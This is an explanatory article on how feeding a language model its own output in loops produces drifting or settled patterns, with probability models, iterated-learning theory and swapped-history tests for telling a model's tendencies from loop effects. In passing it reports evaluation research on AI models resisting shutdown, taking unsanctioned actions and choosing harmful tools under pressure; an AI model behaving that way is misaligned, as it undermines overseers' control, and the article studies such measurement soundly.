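# Telling a language model's own tendencies apart from the effects of feeding it its own text

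## What a feedback loop measures

In research on language models, a feedback loop is a procedure in which a model's output becomes part of its next input, with no retraining in between. Researchers set up such loops on purpose when they have a model rewrite one text fifty times or let two copies of it converse. Software agents routinely run in loops, since an agent that works for hours has to go back to its own record of what it did. Loops often end in recognisable patterns, such as a text drifting toward one tone or an agent repeating a task it finished long ago. These patterns sometimes reflect the model's own tendencies, but they can also come from repetition, chance or the way the loop was built. Nobody can tell from the last page of a transcript which of these caused the pattern.

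### How a model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, puts one token at roughly three quarters of an English word. The context is all the text the model receives at one step, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any earlier conversation and any documents added by the surrounding software. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the context. The model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

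Temperature, written $T$, controls how random the draw is. It raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T=2$ they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At $T=0$ the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Their providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), partly because lower settings make the models more likely to repeat near-identical passages endlessly.

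### The three parts of a loop

A loop consists of a state, an output and an update rule. The state $x_t$ is the text that the model receives at step $t$. The output $y_t$ is a draw from the model's probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$y_t \sim p_T(y \mid x_t)$$

The update rule $U$ builds the next input from the last one and the new output:

$$x_{t+1} = U(x_t, y_t)$$

A run is the whole sequence of steps from the opening prompt $x_0$ to the last output. Its endpoint is its state at the last step, which researchers usually describe by a feature such as topic, tone or the cluster of similar texts it falls into. Kaplanski uses the same decomposition and distinguishes three common update rules, which append the output to the old text, replace the old text with it, or add it as a labelled turn in a dialogue. Most loops in the literature follow one of four designs.

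| Design | Example | What the update rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting chain | A model paraphrases a news story, then its own paraphrase, fifty times over | Replaces the old text and repeats the instruction |
| Growing transcript | A model continues a story, then continues the longer story | Appends each output to everything before it |
| Two copies in dialogue | Two instances of one model chat with no set topic | Adds each output as a turn with a speaker's label |
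| Agent working from its own log | A coding agent runs a test, notes the result and plans the next edit from its notes | Appends actions and results, and cuts or summarises old entries when space runs out |

The dialogue design is also called self-play, and its best-known transcripts come from Anthropic's Claude models. An agent's loop is less closed than the others because tool results bring in text that the model did not write. Training new models on model output is a different process because it changes the model's parameters, while a feedback loop changes only the text that the model receives.

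With the three parts in place, it is easy to write down what an endpoint depends on. The probability that one step leads from state $x$ to state $x'$ is the total probability of all outputs that the update rule would turn into $x'$:

$$K(x' \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,U(x,y)=x'} p_T(y \mid x)$$

Applying $K$ to the opening prompt $N$ times gives the distribution of endpoints after $N$ steps. This distribution depends on the model, through $p$, but also on the temperature, the update rule, the opening prompt and the number of steps, so an endpoint is a property of all of these together.

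Changing the update rule can change the output of a feedback loop even when the generator stays the same. In a toy example, a generator has a three-word vocabulary, A, B and C, ranked in that order, and always writes the highest-ranking word missing from its context. If the update rule keeps only the latest word, the run goes A, B, A, B. If it keeps the latest two, the run goes A, B, C, A, B, C.

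Real models behave much like this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences for fifteen rounds, each round starting from the previous paraphrase. The texts settled into a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. When the researchers supplied the last two paraphrases and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

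The instruction matters as well. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran one model in two rewriting chains. Repeated paraphrasing converged on a stable cluster of similar texts, while repeated negation wandered without settling. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls whether a chain settles, but an experiment with only one model cannot show how much the model contributes. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did vary the model. In some of their chains, texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B. Both the instruction and the model therefore matter. So does the update rule: when Kaplanski inserted outside text into running loops, the effect depended on which update rule the loop used.

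### Tendency as a frequency

A tendency is how often a model shows a behaviour over a stated range of prompts and settings. Much of the literature uses the word propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, contrast it with capability: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. If $q$ stands for a prompt together with its settings, and $w(q)$ for its share of the stated range, the tendency toward behaviour $B$ is

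$$t(B) = \sum_q w(q)\,P(B \mid q)$$

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose harmful tools under pressure. Its score is the proportion of scenarios in a specified context that end in a misaligned action. The same model gets one score under maximum pressure and another under no pressure.

The stated range is essential to the definition. Take a model that apologises in 2% of its answers to coding questions and in 40% of its answers to complaints. Its tendency to apologise is 21% on an even mix of the two, and about 6% on a mix with nine coding questions to every complaint. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects to single propensity scores in general for this reason, and proposes estimating an underlying trait that would predict behaviour on new tasks too. A frequency does not explain the behaviour, but an evaluator can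 measure it with few assumptions and compare it across conditions.

Much of the evidence for why a model behaves as it does comes from comparing its behaviour across conditions. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that humans would disapprove of, in 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces. The researchers varied twelve features of the scenarios. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and six were not, such as irrelevant filler or an instruction to act independently. The two groups predicted the behaviour about equally well. Using cases like shutdown resistance, the researchers argue that the same observed rate can have quite different explanations. The model may have a general propensity for self-preservation, or the scenario may be one of many that could push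 it into almost any behaviour. Removing the threat and measuring again helps to distinguish these explanations. A feedback loop poses the same problem, complicated by the fact that the model has written most of the scenario itself.

### Four readings of a striking endpoint

If a model rewrites a news story fifty times, each time starting from its previous version, and ends with a cheerful fable, it might also produce one when asked to rewrite the original story once on a fresh prompt (a new context with none of its earlier output). In that case the fable reflects an ordinary tendency of the model, and the other forty-nine rewrites weren't needed to produce it.

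A small but real bias may instead have accumulated. If each rewrite has a 3% chance of turning a sober text cheerful, and no rewrite ever turns it back, 78% of runs will be cheerful after fifty steps. Perez and colleagues designed their chains to look for effects of this kind. They started from twenty human-written texts, ran six models for fifty steps under three different instructions, and compared the texts after one step with the texts after many. A text's reading difficulty, for example, could stay the same after one rewrite but change dramatically over a whole chain. Later texts differed from first-step texts more often when the instruction was loose ("take inspiration from this text", "continue it") than when it asked for a faithful paraphrase. If a small bias has accumulated, an evaluator can learn something about the model under that instruction from the direction of the drift. But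 the share of runs that end up cheerful, 78% in the example above, is not the rate at which the model turns a sober text cheerful in a single rewrite, which is only 3%.

Chance can produce an equally settled result. In lock-in, a run stays with whatever it happened to produce early, and runs share no preferred direction. For example, one chain might introduce a talking fox at the fourth step and keep it to the end, while another keeps a lighthouse. Each transcript, taken alone, looks like evidence of an attractor, a kind of output that runs from different starting points approach and then stay near. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a partial example of lock-in from Vending-Bench, a test where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. The stronger models usually finish with a profit, yet all of them occasionally break down in a "meltdown" loop,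 and few of those runs recover. Someone who saw only one of the derailed runs would badly misjudge the model's usual performance. The example is only partial because breakdowns that recur in every model have something in common beyond an unlucky start.

The remaining possibility is that the opening prompt, the update rule or the sampler produced the pattern. *T1* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, reports a clear case. A mismatch between the space available and the length of the requested summaries made 98.3% of full summaries fail, and the fallback kept only a short fragment of each agent's history. Without a record of what they had done, the agents repeated completed work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Someone reading the logs could have mistaken this for stubbornness or excessive caution.

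The sampler's effect is harder to isolate. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on competition mathematics problems and counted an answer as looping if some sequence of thirty tokens appeared in it at least twenty times. Under greedy decoding, a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its answers, and at higher temperatures the looping largely disappeared. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs the small model was trained on, looped in only 4% of its answers under the same greedy decoding. Greedy decoding exposed a weakness that the small model had to a much greater degree, so two of the four readings hold at once. Mixtures like this are probably common, and an evaluator will more often be estimating how much each reading contributes than choosing a single one.

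The researcher's choice of which runs to report is also part of the set-up. An experimenter who tries many opening prompts and publishes the strangest run has partly produced the strangeness. Järviniemi and colleagues faced the same problem in work that didn't involve feedback loops. Their first scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. After such a search, almost any further change to the scenario tends to lower the rate through regression to the mean, and a careless analyst would attribute the drop to the change itself. To avoid this mistake, they tested their revisions on randomly chosen configurations and randomly chosen models. Few collections of striking self-play transcripts include a comparable account of how the researchers found them.

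### What a loop result can predict

How we interpret a loop result determines which other situations it applies to. Long agent runs are also loops, so a pattern that depends on accumulation or on the update rule may matter a great deal there even if it never appears in a single answer. For example, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models execute long tasks worse when their own past errors remain in the context. Gemma3 12B performed better when it could see only its most recent turns, and shorter windows helped more.

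*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full context and by half with a compressed one. The tasks probably account for the disagreement. In the 2025 experiment each step needed only the latest state, so a short window discarded little besides errors, whereas the 2026 tasks had many interdependent steps. When the later study put all the operations into a single prompt, success started lower but fell at nearly the same rate. So some of the decline in long runs does not come from feedback between turns, and an evaluator who sees performance fall in a loop cannot assume that the loop is the cause.

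Inference from loops to single answers is weaker, and it fails in both directions. When Perez and colleagues asked models to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's writing was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. This reversal means that neither measurement can substitute for the other, although the models are now too old for the ranking itself to matter to anyone choosing a system.

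A claim about what a model prefers also requires a choice between alternatives. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a task in which a red pot holds 100 dollars, a blue pot holds 101, and the model must take the larger sum. Even a slight preference for red makes a model fail. If the blue pot holds 200 dollars, only a much stronger preference does, so the amount of money the model gives up measures how strong its preference is. A conversation that ends in fifty turns of mutual gratitude contains no such choice. To find out whether the model favours gratitude over other topics, an evaluator would have to offer it a choice between them on fresh prompts and see what it gives up for gratitude.

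## How repetition turns a small bias, or none, into a strong pattern

Two copies of a model can end most of their conversations on the same topic even though the model rarely brings that topic up. Suppose each turn is either on ordinary topics or on one unusual topic, B. A conversation on ordinary topics moves to B with probability 0.03 per turn, and a conversation on B moves back with probability 0.003. Every conversation starts on ordinary topics, so 3% of first turns are on B. By turn 30, about 58% of conversations are on B, and in the long run 91% are. One explanation of how Claude's self-play conversations end relies on this kind of accumulation.

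### Two small probabilities

Write $a$ for the probability of moving to B and $b$ for the probability of moving back. The share of conversations on B at turn $n$ is

$$P_n = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-(1-a-b)^n\right)$$

The fraction $a/(a+b)$ is the long-run share of conversations on B, here 0.03/0.033, or 91%. At that share, as many conversations move to B each turn as move back, because 3% of the 9% not on B and 0.3% of the 91% on B are each about 0.27% of the total. The term $(1-a-b)^n$ measures how much the starting point still matters, and it falls from 0.37 at turn 30 to 0.03 at turn 100.

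On average, a conversation takes 33 turns to reach B and then stays there for 333. Someone reading a sixty-turn transcript will therefore usually see one move to B and no move back, so the change looks irreversible. Other pairs of probabilities show that the endpoint alone can establish little.

| Chance of moving to B | Chance of moving back | B at turn 1 | B at turn 30 | B in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
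| 0.3 | 0.03 | 30% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 3% | 58% | 91% |
| 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.3% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 3% | 42% | 50% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the same 91% can come from a model that opens with B in 30% of conversations or in 0.3%. In the bottom row the model has no preference between B and ordinary topics, but B's share still rises from 3% to 42% in thirty turns because every conversation started on ordinary topics. An evaluator can detect this by starting some conversations on B and counting how many leave.

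The model does not change between turn 1 and turn 30. In the original example, it always produces B with probability 0.03 when the context is on ordinary topics and 0.997 when the context is already on B. The loop changes only how often each kind of context comes up.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation treats the conversation as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007, *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*). The formula also requires the two probabilities to stay constant from turn to turn.

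A rewriting chain comes close to meeting these conditions, because the model receives only the latest text. But texts that share a label such as "on B" can still differ in ways that affect what comes next. A growing transcript breaks the assumption more seriously. The model receives every earlier turn, so its context holds one turn about B after the first turn on B and forty after the fortieth. The chance of leaving B may then fall with every turn, or rise if long repetition prompts a change of subject. If we treat the whole transcript as the state, the next step depends only on the present state, but a transcript that only gets longer never returns to an earlier state, so it has no long-run distribution to settle into.

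To check whether the probabilities are constant, an evaluator can compare how often conversations leave B after one, ten and thirty turns there. If they are constant, the rate should be the same each time. A falling rate suggests that they aren't, but doesn't prove it, because some conversations may leave B more easily than others. Those conversations leave first, so the rate among the rest drops even though no conversation's own chance of leaving has changed.

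### A strong pattern with no bias

A Pólya urn can serve as a simple model of a growing transcript. The urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball with the same mark. If the share of As is $x$, the next ball added is an A with probability $x$, so the expected share after adding it is still $x$. Averaged over many runs, the share of As stays at one half.

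Individual runs, however, are equally likely to end with any number of As, from none to all. The probability of drawing A, A, B in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A have the same probability, so a run of three draws contains exactly two As with probability 1/4. The same is true of zero, one and three As. In general, any particular order with $k$ As in $n$ draws has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such orders. Multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$.

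After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and the number of As is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. In 20 of those 99 outcomes, at least 90 of the balls are the same type, so about a fifth of runs end that way. If each new ball had instead been chosen by a fair coin flip, fewer than one run in a quadrillion would end that way.

Early draws affect the final share most. A first draw of A raises the share of As from 1/2 to 2/3, while the 98th draw moves it by less than a percentage point. In three-quarters of very long runs, the mark drawn first ends up in the majority. Starting with more balls makes the long-run share of As vary less between runs. Its standard deviation is 0.29 when the urn starts with one ball of each kind and 0.11 when it starts with ten of each. A longer opening prompt might steady a feedback loop in the same way. But a language model need not repeat a topic in proportion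 to its share of the context. If it repeats the leading topic more than proportionally, one topic can take over completely.

### Averages and spreads

The two examples suggest that we can tell a bias from lock-in by running the same loop many times and recording the share of turns on topic B in each run. A bias toward B shifts the average share, while lock-in spreads the runs out around an unchanged average.

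If $m$ is the average share and the $n$ turns of a run were independent, the variance of the share across runs would be

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n}$$

For the urn with one ball of each kind, the variance is $(n+2)/3$ times that of independent 50/50 draws, or about 33 times for 98 draws. A ratio far above 1 means that earlier turns are influencing later ones. A high ratio does not rule out a bias, since an urn that starts with two As and one B produces an average of 2/3 As and also a wide spread.

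If an evaluator records only whether the last turn is on B, the variance is always $m(1-m)$, so the spread adds no information beyond the average. It helps to record a share over many turns instead, or a graded score such as sentiment.

Slow switching can also look like lock-in. In the two-state model with both switching probabilities at 0.03, and half the runs started on each topic, the standard deviation over 100 turns is about 0.26, close to the urn's. Over 10,000 turns it falls to 0.03, while the urn's stays at 0.29. Comparing runs of different lengths can distinguish slow switching from lock-in, although few experimenters will want to pay for 10,000 turns.

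Few published self-play experiments have enough runs to use the average with confidence either. If the results vary as much as the urn's, the average of twenty runs has a standard error of about 0.065. With no bias at all, three runs out of three finish on the same side a quarter of the time. For real topics, one half is also not a natural baseline, because gratitude and car repair are not interchangeable the way the marks A and B are. The evaluator therefore also needs an estimate of how often the topic in question appears without the loop.

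### Chains of learners

Researchers studying how languages evolve developed a more general account of how repetition affects a bias. In iterated learning, a learner sees data, such as a set of utterances, and infers which language produced them. The learner then produces new utterances, which become the next learner's data. Griffiths and Kalish asked whether this process could explain features that all human languages share.

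They assumed that the learners are Bayesian. Each one starts with a prior, $P(h)$, which gives the probability of every hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. After seeing data $d$, the learner computes a posterior:

$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Griffiths and Kalish recommend thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. This prior includes everything that makes a language easier or harder to learn, such as memory limits and experience from other domains.

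Suppose each learner samples a hypothesis according to its posterior probability, so that a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.7 wins 70% of the time. Then the chain converges to the prior. To see why, suppose the hypothesis of one learner already follows the prior. The data that this learner produces then follow $P(d)$, and the next learner's hypothesis has the distribution

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h)$$

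The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under $h$ sum to 1. Adding another learner therefore leaves the prior unchanged, and other starting distributions approach it by a standard theorem on Markov chains. Intuitively, this is because the opening data are one piece of evidence, while the prior affects every learner in the chain. The theorem requires that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. This condition fails if two languages have nothing in common and speakers make no errors, because every learner then copies the last one and the chain keeps its starting language.

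Learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis produce a different result from learners who sample. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, speakers of each of two languages say a certain word in response to some objects but not others. If the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the prior for the first language is 0.6, then learners who sample end up with the first language 60% of the time, which is exactly the prior.

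Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis choose the first language every time they see data about objects on which the languages agree, because such data favour neither language and the choice depends on the prior. As a result, a chain in the second language moves to the first in 52.5% of steps, while a chain in the first moves to the second in only 2.5%. By the long-run formula from the two-state example, chains are in the first language 0.525/0.55 of the time, or 95%.

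That 95% stays the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95. A chain that ends on one language 95% of the time could therefore come from a very strong bias or from one just large enough to break ties. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, showed that transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universal patterns. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* explains that, on their account, the strength of a constraint on learners may be unrelated to how strongly languages reflect it.

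A weak bias does not always produce a strong pattern, however. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) combined a Bayesian model with an experiment on adults learning an artificial language. It found that weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate, but that the opposite can also happen. Results for a single chain also do not necessarily hold for groups. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews work in which learners with different biases share one chain, and the variants favoured by the stronger biases tend to prevail.

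### Can a chain reveal a model's prior?

If chains of learners who sample converge to their prior, then running such a chain is a way to measure that prior. Psychologists have used this method on people for years. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. To find its prior for how long men live, they gave it a man's current age and asked for his total lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of twelve rounds each per task, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 received only the newest number each time, so the loop satisfies the Markov assumption much better than a conversation does.

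For everyday quantities such as lifespans, film takings and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched those from people. One exception was the length of Egyptian pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more sensibly.

The researchers also ran a task about causes, in which GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switches genes on or off, and they used the priors elicited this way to predict its answers to new questions. For proteins that switch genes on, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, against 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlation was 0.79 with the elicited priors and 0.72 with the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. On these numbers, the elicited priors help only a little.

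Zhu and Griffiths also asked about events whose dates are unknown, and obtained median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. Nobody can check the prior behind these dates, so the result is credible only if the method is valid for a language model.

They acknowledge that it is valid only if the model answers roughly as a Bayesian who samples from a posterior. Perez and colleagues think it may be problematic to assume that language models have priors as humans do, and designed their own method to avoid the assumption. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the related question of whether models decide by sampling or deterministically, using proportion estimation as a test case. This matters because learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis can converge to something quite different from their prior.

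Part of this dispute is only about what to call the result. Any loop with fixed transition probabilities settles into some long-run distribution, whether or not anything in the loop is Bayesian, provided it can move between all its states and doesn't simply cycle. Calling that distribution a prior is a further claim about how the model arrives at its answers.

The coin task in Zhu and Griffiths's study shows why the further claim needs evidence. GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. The software then simulated ten flips of a coin with that probability. Over twelve rounds, the estimates moved toward a U-shaped distribution, with most near 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths read this distribution as GPT-4's prior and note that it matches the human prior.

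But a program with no prior assumptions about coins could also produce a U shape. Suppose it reports the share of heads it has just seen, and that estimate sets the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Seven heads in ten flips give an estimate of 0.7. If the next ten flips include eight heads, the estimate becomes 0.8. The average estimate across chains doesn't change, but the chains spread out, and a chain that reaches 0 or 1 can never leave. If $p$ is the estimate, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ falls by exactly a tenth each round, and more than half of all chains are stuck at 0 or 1 by the twelfth. This process is called lock-in, and the U shape it produces isn't evidence of which coins the program assumes are common.

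Comparing chains with different starting points can distinguish these explanations. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the chains have converged to a prior, all three starting points should lead to the same distribution. If GPT-4 was mostly repeating what it saw, about 70% of the chains that started at 0.7 should end near 1, but only about 30% of those that started at 0.3 should.

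A test that compares only typical values would not catch the problem. Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as having converged after one round, although the distribution kept moving toward the U shape. In the task about causes, they judged convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they used it for coins too, it could easily have missed that the spread was widening while the centre stayed the same. The lifespan result is less open to this objection, because nothing would lead a program that only repeated ages to produce realistic lifespans.

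### The telephone game

Perez and colleagues studied whole texts instead of single numbers. Their design follows the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. For each model and instruction, they ran five chains from each of twenty starting texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments). The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

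One of the comments is a furious message to someone who had insulted the writer's service in Vietnam. After fifty rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it is still about ending a friendship but reads like a polite letter. Fifty rounds of taking inspiration turn the original into a short essay about authentic relationships, and fifty continuations turn it into a tribute to a dead friend.

At every step, the researchers measured four properties of each text. Automatic classifiers scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and positivity from −1 to 1, a readability formula estimated the years of schooling a reader would need, and the number of characters gave the length. The researchers compared first-step texts with later ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the 100 texts at each step. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it responds to a change in the average, the spread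 or the shape. It can therefore show that later texts differ from first-step texts, but not whether a bias or lock-in caused the difference. The test also assumes independent observations, but the five chains from the same text are related, and every later text descends from a first-step one. The p-values are therefore best treated as a rough guide.

The distribution of toxicity fell to a narrow peak near zero within a few steps. Positivity hardly changed under rephrasing but shifted under the looser instructions. With both Llama models, positivity split into two groups of texts, one more positive than the other, which an average alone would have hidden.

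### Attractor position and strength

To measure attraction, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the value of a property after fifty steps from its value in the original text:

$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

They then assumed that the same line would apply to the next fifty steps, and the fifty after that. If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeated application leads to a fixed point, which they call the position of the attractor:

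$$l = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

The strength is $1-s$. If the slope is 0, the starting text makes no difference to the predicted result and the strength is 1. If the slope is 1, the strength is 0. The researchers intend strength to run from 0 to 1, so the definition works only if the slope is not negative.

For example, suppose a regression on positivity gives $I=0.4$ and $s=0.2$. The attractor is at 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and its strength is 0.8, so each block of fifty steps removes 80% of the remaining distance to it. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 is predicted to score 0.28 after fifty steps and 0.46 after a hundred. A cheerful one that starts at 0.9 is predicted to score 0.58 and then 0.52.

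The two-state conversation fits this scheme exactly. If a turn on B counts as 1 and any other turn as 0, the slope over thirty turns is 0.37 and the intercept is 0.58, so the attractor is 0.91 and its strength is 0.63.

Strength depends on the number of steps. If each step removes 3% of the remaining distance, the same model has a strength of 0.26 over ten steps and 0.78 over fifty. Strengths are therefore comparable only between chains of the same length. To validate the method, the researchers estimated attractors from the first ten steps and judged by eye that the predictions matched the texts after fifty.

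A line fitted to averages can also place an attractor at a value no text reaches. Suppose half of all chains end at a positivity of 0.9 and the other half at −0.7, regardless of where they started. The fitted line is flat at 0.1, so the method reports an attractor there with the maximum strength of 1. Positivity did split into two groups in the Llama chains, so the estimated position needs to be read alongside the full distribution. It also means little that every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this technical sense, because any slope between −1 and 1 produces one, and random error in measuring the original texts is enough to flatten a slope.

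Continuing a text led to stronger attraction than taking inspiration from it, by 0.08 to 0.28 (a 95% credible interval), and taking inspiration led to stronger attraction than rephrasing, by 0.04 to 0.24. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B had weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B.

Strong attraction does not necessarily mean a strong preference. In the continuation chains, each model received only the previous continuation, so the original text was gone after one step and its influence was bound to fade quickly. Similarly, in Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, chains of learners who sample converge faster when speakers make more errors, even though the prior stays the same. Perez and colleagues partly addressed this concern by varying only how much freedom a single task allowed, asking Llama3-8B for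 changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom produced stronger attraction for every property except length, which the wording of the instruction did little to constrain.

The estimates for Llama3-8B held up with 100 starting texts and with five different phrasings of each instruction. In two models compared before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants, fine-tuning moved the attractors toward shorter and harder texts. It also strengthened attraction for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty. When Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B took turns in one chain, the attractor often lay between those of the two models alone, but not always, so an evaluator can't predict a mixed chain by averaging.

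All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Later experiments by Tacheny and Kaplanski support the broader finding that the set-up shapes the endpoint, but neither study remeasured the four text properties, so the positions and the ranking of models still need testing on newer systems. The method also needs to change, because the paraphrase chains in Wang and colleagues' study alternated between two forms. A regression that uses only the text at step fifty always samples such a cycle at the same point, so it would show one stable endpoint where there are two.

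## Does the model react to its own text? Tests with swapped histories

A wide spread across runs shows that earlier turns influence later ones, but it doesn't show which feature of the earlier text influences them. A model might continue a text the same way whoever wrote it, or it might respond differently to its own text. An experimenter can test this by pausing a run, replacing the model's earlier text with other text, and comparing what the model writes next. The altered context is called a swapped history.

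### What a swap holds fixed

Let $q$ be the current question, $n$ the turn number, $h$ the model's earlier text and $h'$ the text that replaces it. The effect of the swap on some behaviour $B$ is

$$\Delta = P(B \mid q, n, h') - P(B \mid q, n, h)$$

The test holds the question and the turn number fixed because each can change the output on its own. For instance, accuracy may be lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 because the context is longer. Comparing two histories at turn 100 removes that explanation. Estimating both probabilities takes many samples, since two continuations of the same history also differ by chance.

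In the chain where a news story has become a cheerful fable by its twentieth rewrite, an experimenter can replace the fable with a sober text about the same events and ask for the next rewrite. If the result is about as sober as a first rewrite of a news story, the model was mostly carrying over the tone of its input. If the result is another cheerful fable, the model and the instruction produce that tone even without a cheerful input.

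The choice of replacement text determines what the experiment tests.

| Replacement for the model's earlier text | What the comparison tests | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's answer to the same question | Whether authorship matters | Content, style, length and quality |
| The model's own text from a parallel run | Whether this run's particular content matters | Any other chance difference between the two runs |
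| Corrected or corrupted answers | Whether past errors matter | How likely the model was to write the text |
| The same words in the user's turn | Whether the role label matters | The words may now read as a request or an opinion to respect |
| A paraphrase with the same content | Whether wording matters | Often length and tone |

Swapping text between parallel runs is a direct test for lock-in. Of the two story chains, one settled on a talking fox and the other on a lighthouse. If the experimenter swaps their texts and the fox then appears in the chain that had the lighthouse, the difference between the runs was due to lock-in.

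### Lower entropy on a model's own answers

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, swapped whole answers between models and measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 when the model splits its probability equally between two tokens, and 2.3 when it splits it equally among ten. The software feeds the model an existing answer token by token and records the entropy at each position, so the model does not have to write anything.

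Five assistant models answered the same 20 prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?" They were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Llama then received all the answers in three formats: as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text without chat markers. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn.

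This result alone could mean that Llama's answers are easy for any model to predict. The researchers therefore gave each of the five models the answers of all five. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's text were simply easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. If each model's lowest entropy had fallen on a random model's answers, the chance of all five having it on their own would have been about 1 in 3,125.

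Two models are enough to show why the reciprocal comparison works. Write $H_{ij}$ for the entropy of model $j$ on text by model $i$. The advantage of own text is then

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_{AB} + H_{BA} - H_{AA} - H_{BB}\right)$$

Suppose model A has an entropy of 0.30 on its own text and 0.45 on B's, while B has 0.40 on its own text and 0.50 on A's. The advantage is (0.50 + 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.40)/2, or 0.125 nats. If A's text were easier for both models by the same amount, $H_{AA}$ and $H_{AB}$ would fall equally and the advantage would not change. A general difference in confidence between the two models also cancels out.

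The gap grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A reduction of 0.1 nats is equivalent to having about a tenth fewer equally likely options for the next token, and 0.4 nats to having about a third fewer. However, the small models' own answers were compared with answers from models of 27 to 72 billion parameters, with no reciprocal comparison, so the near-zero gap may partly reflect small models writing less predictable text.

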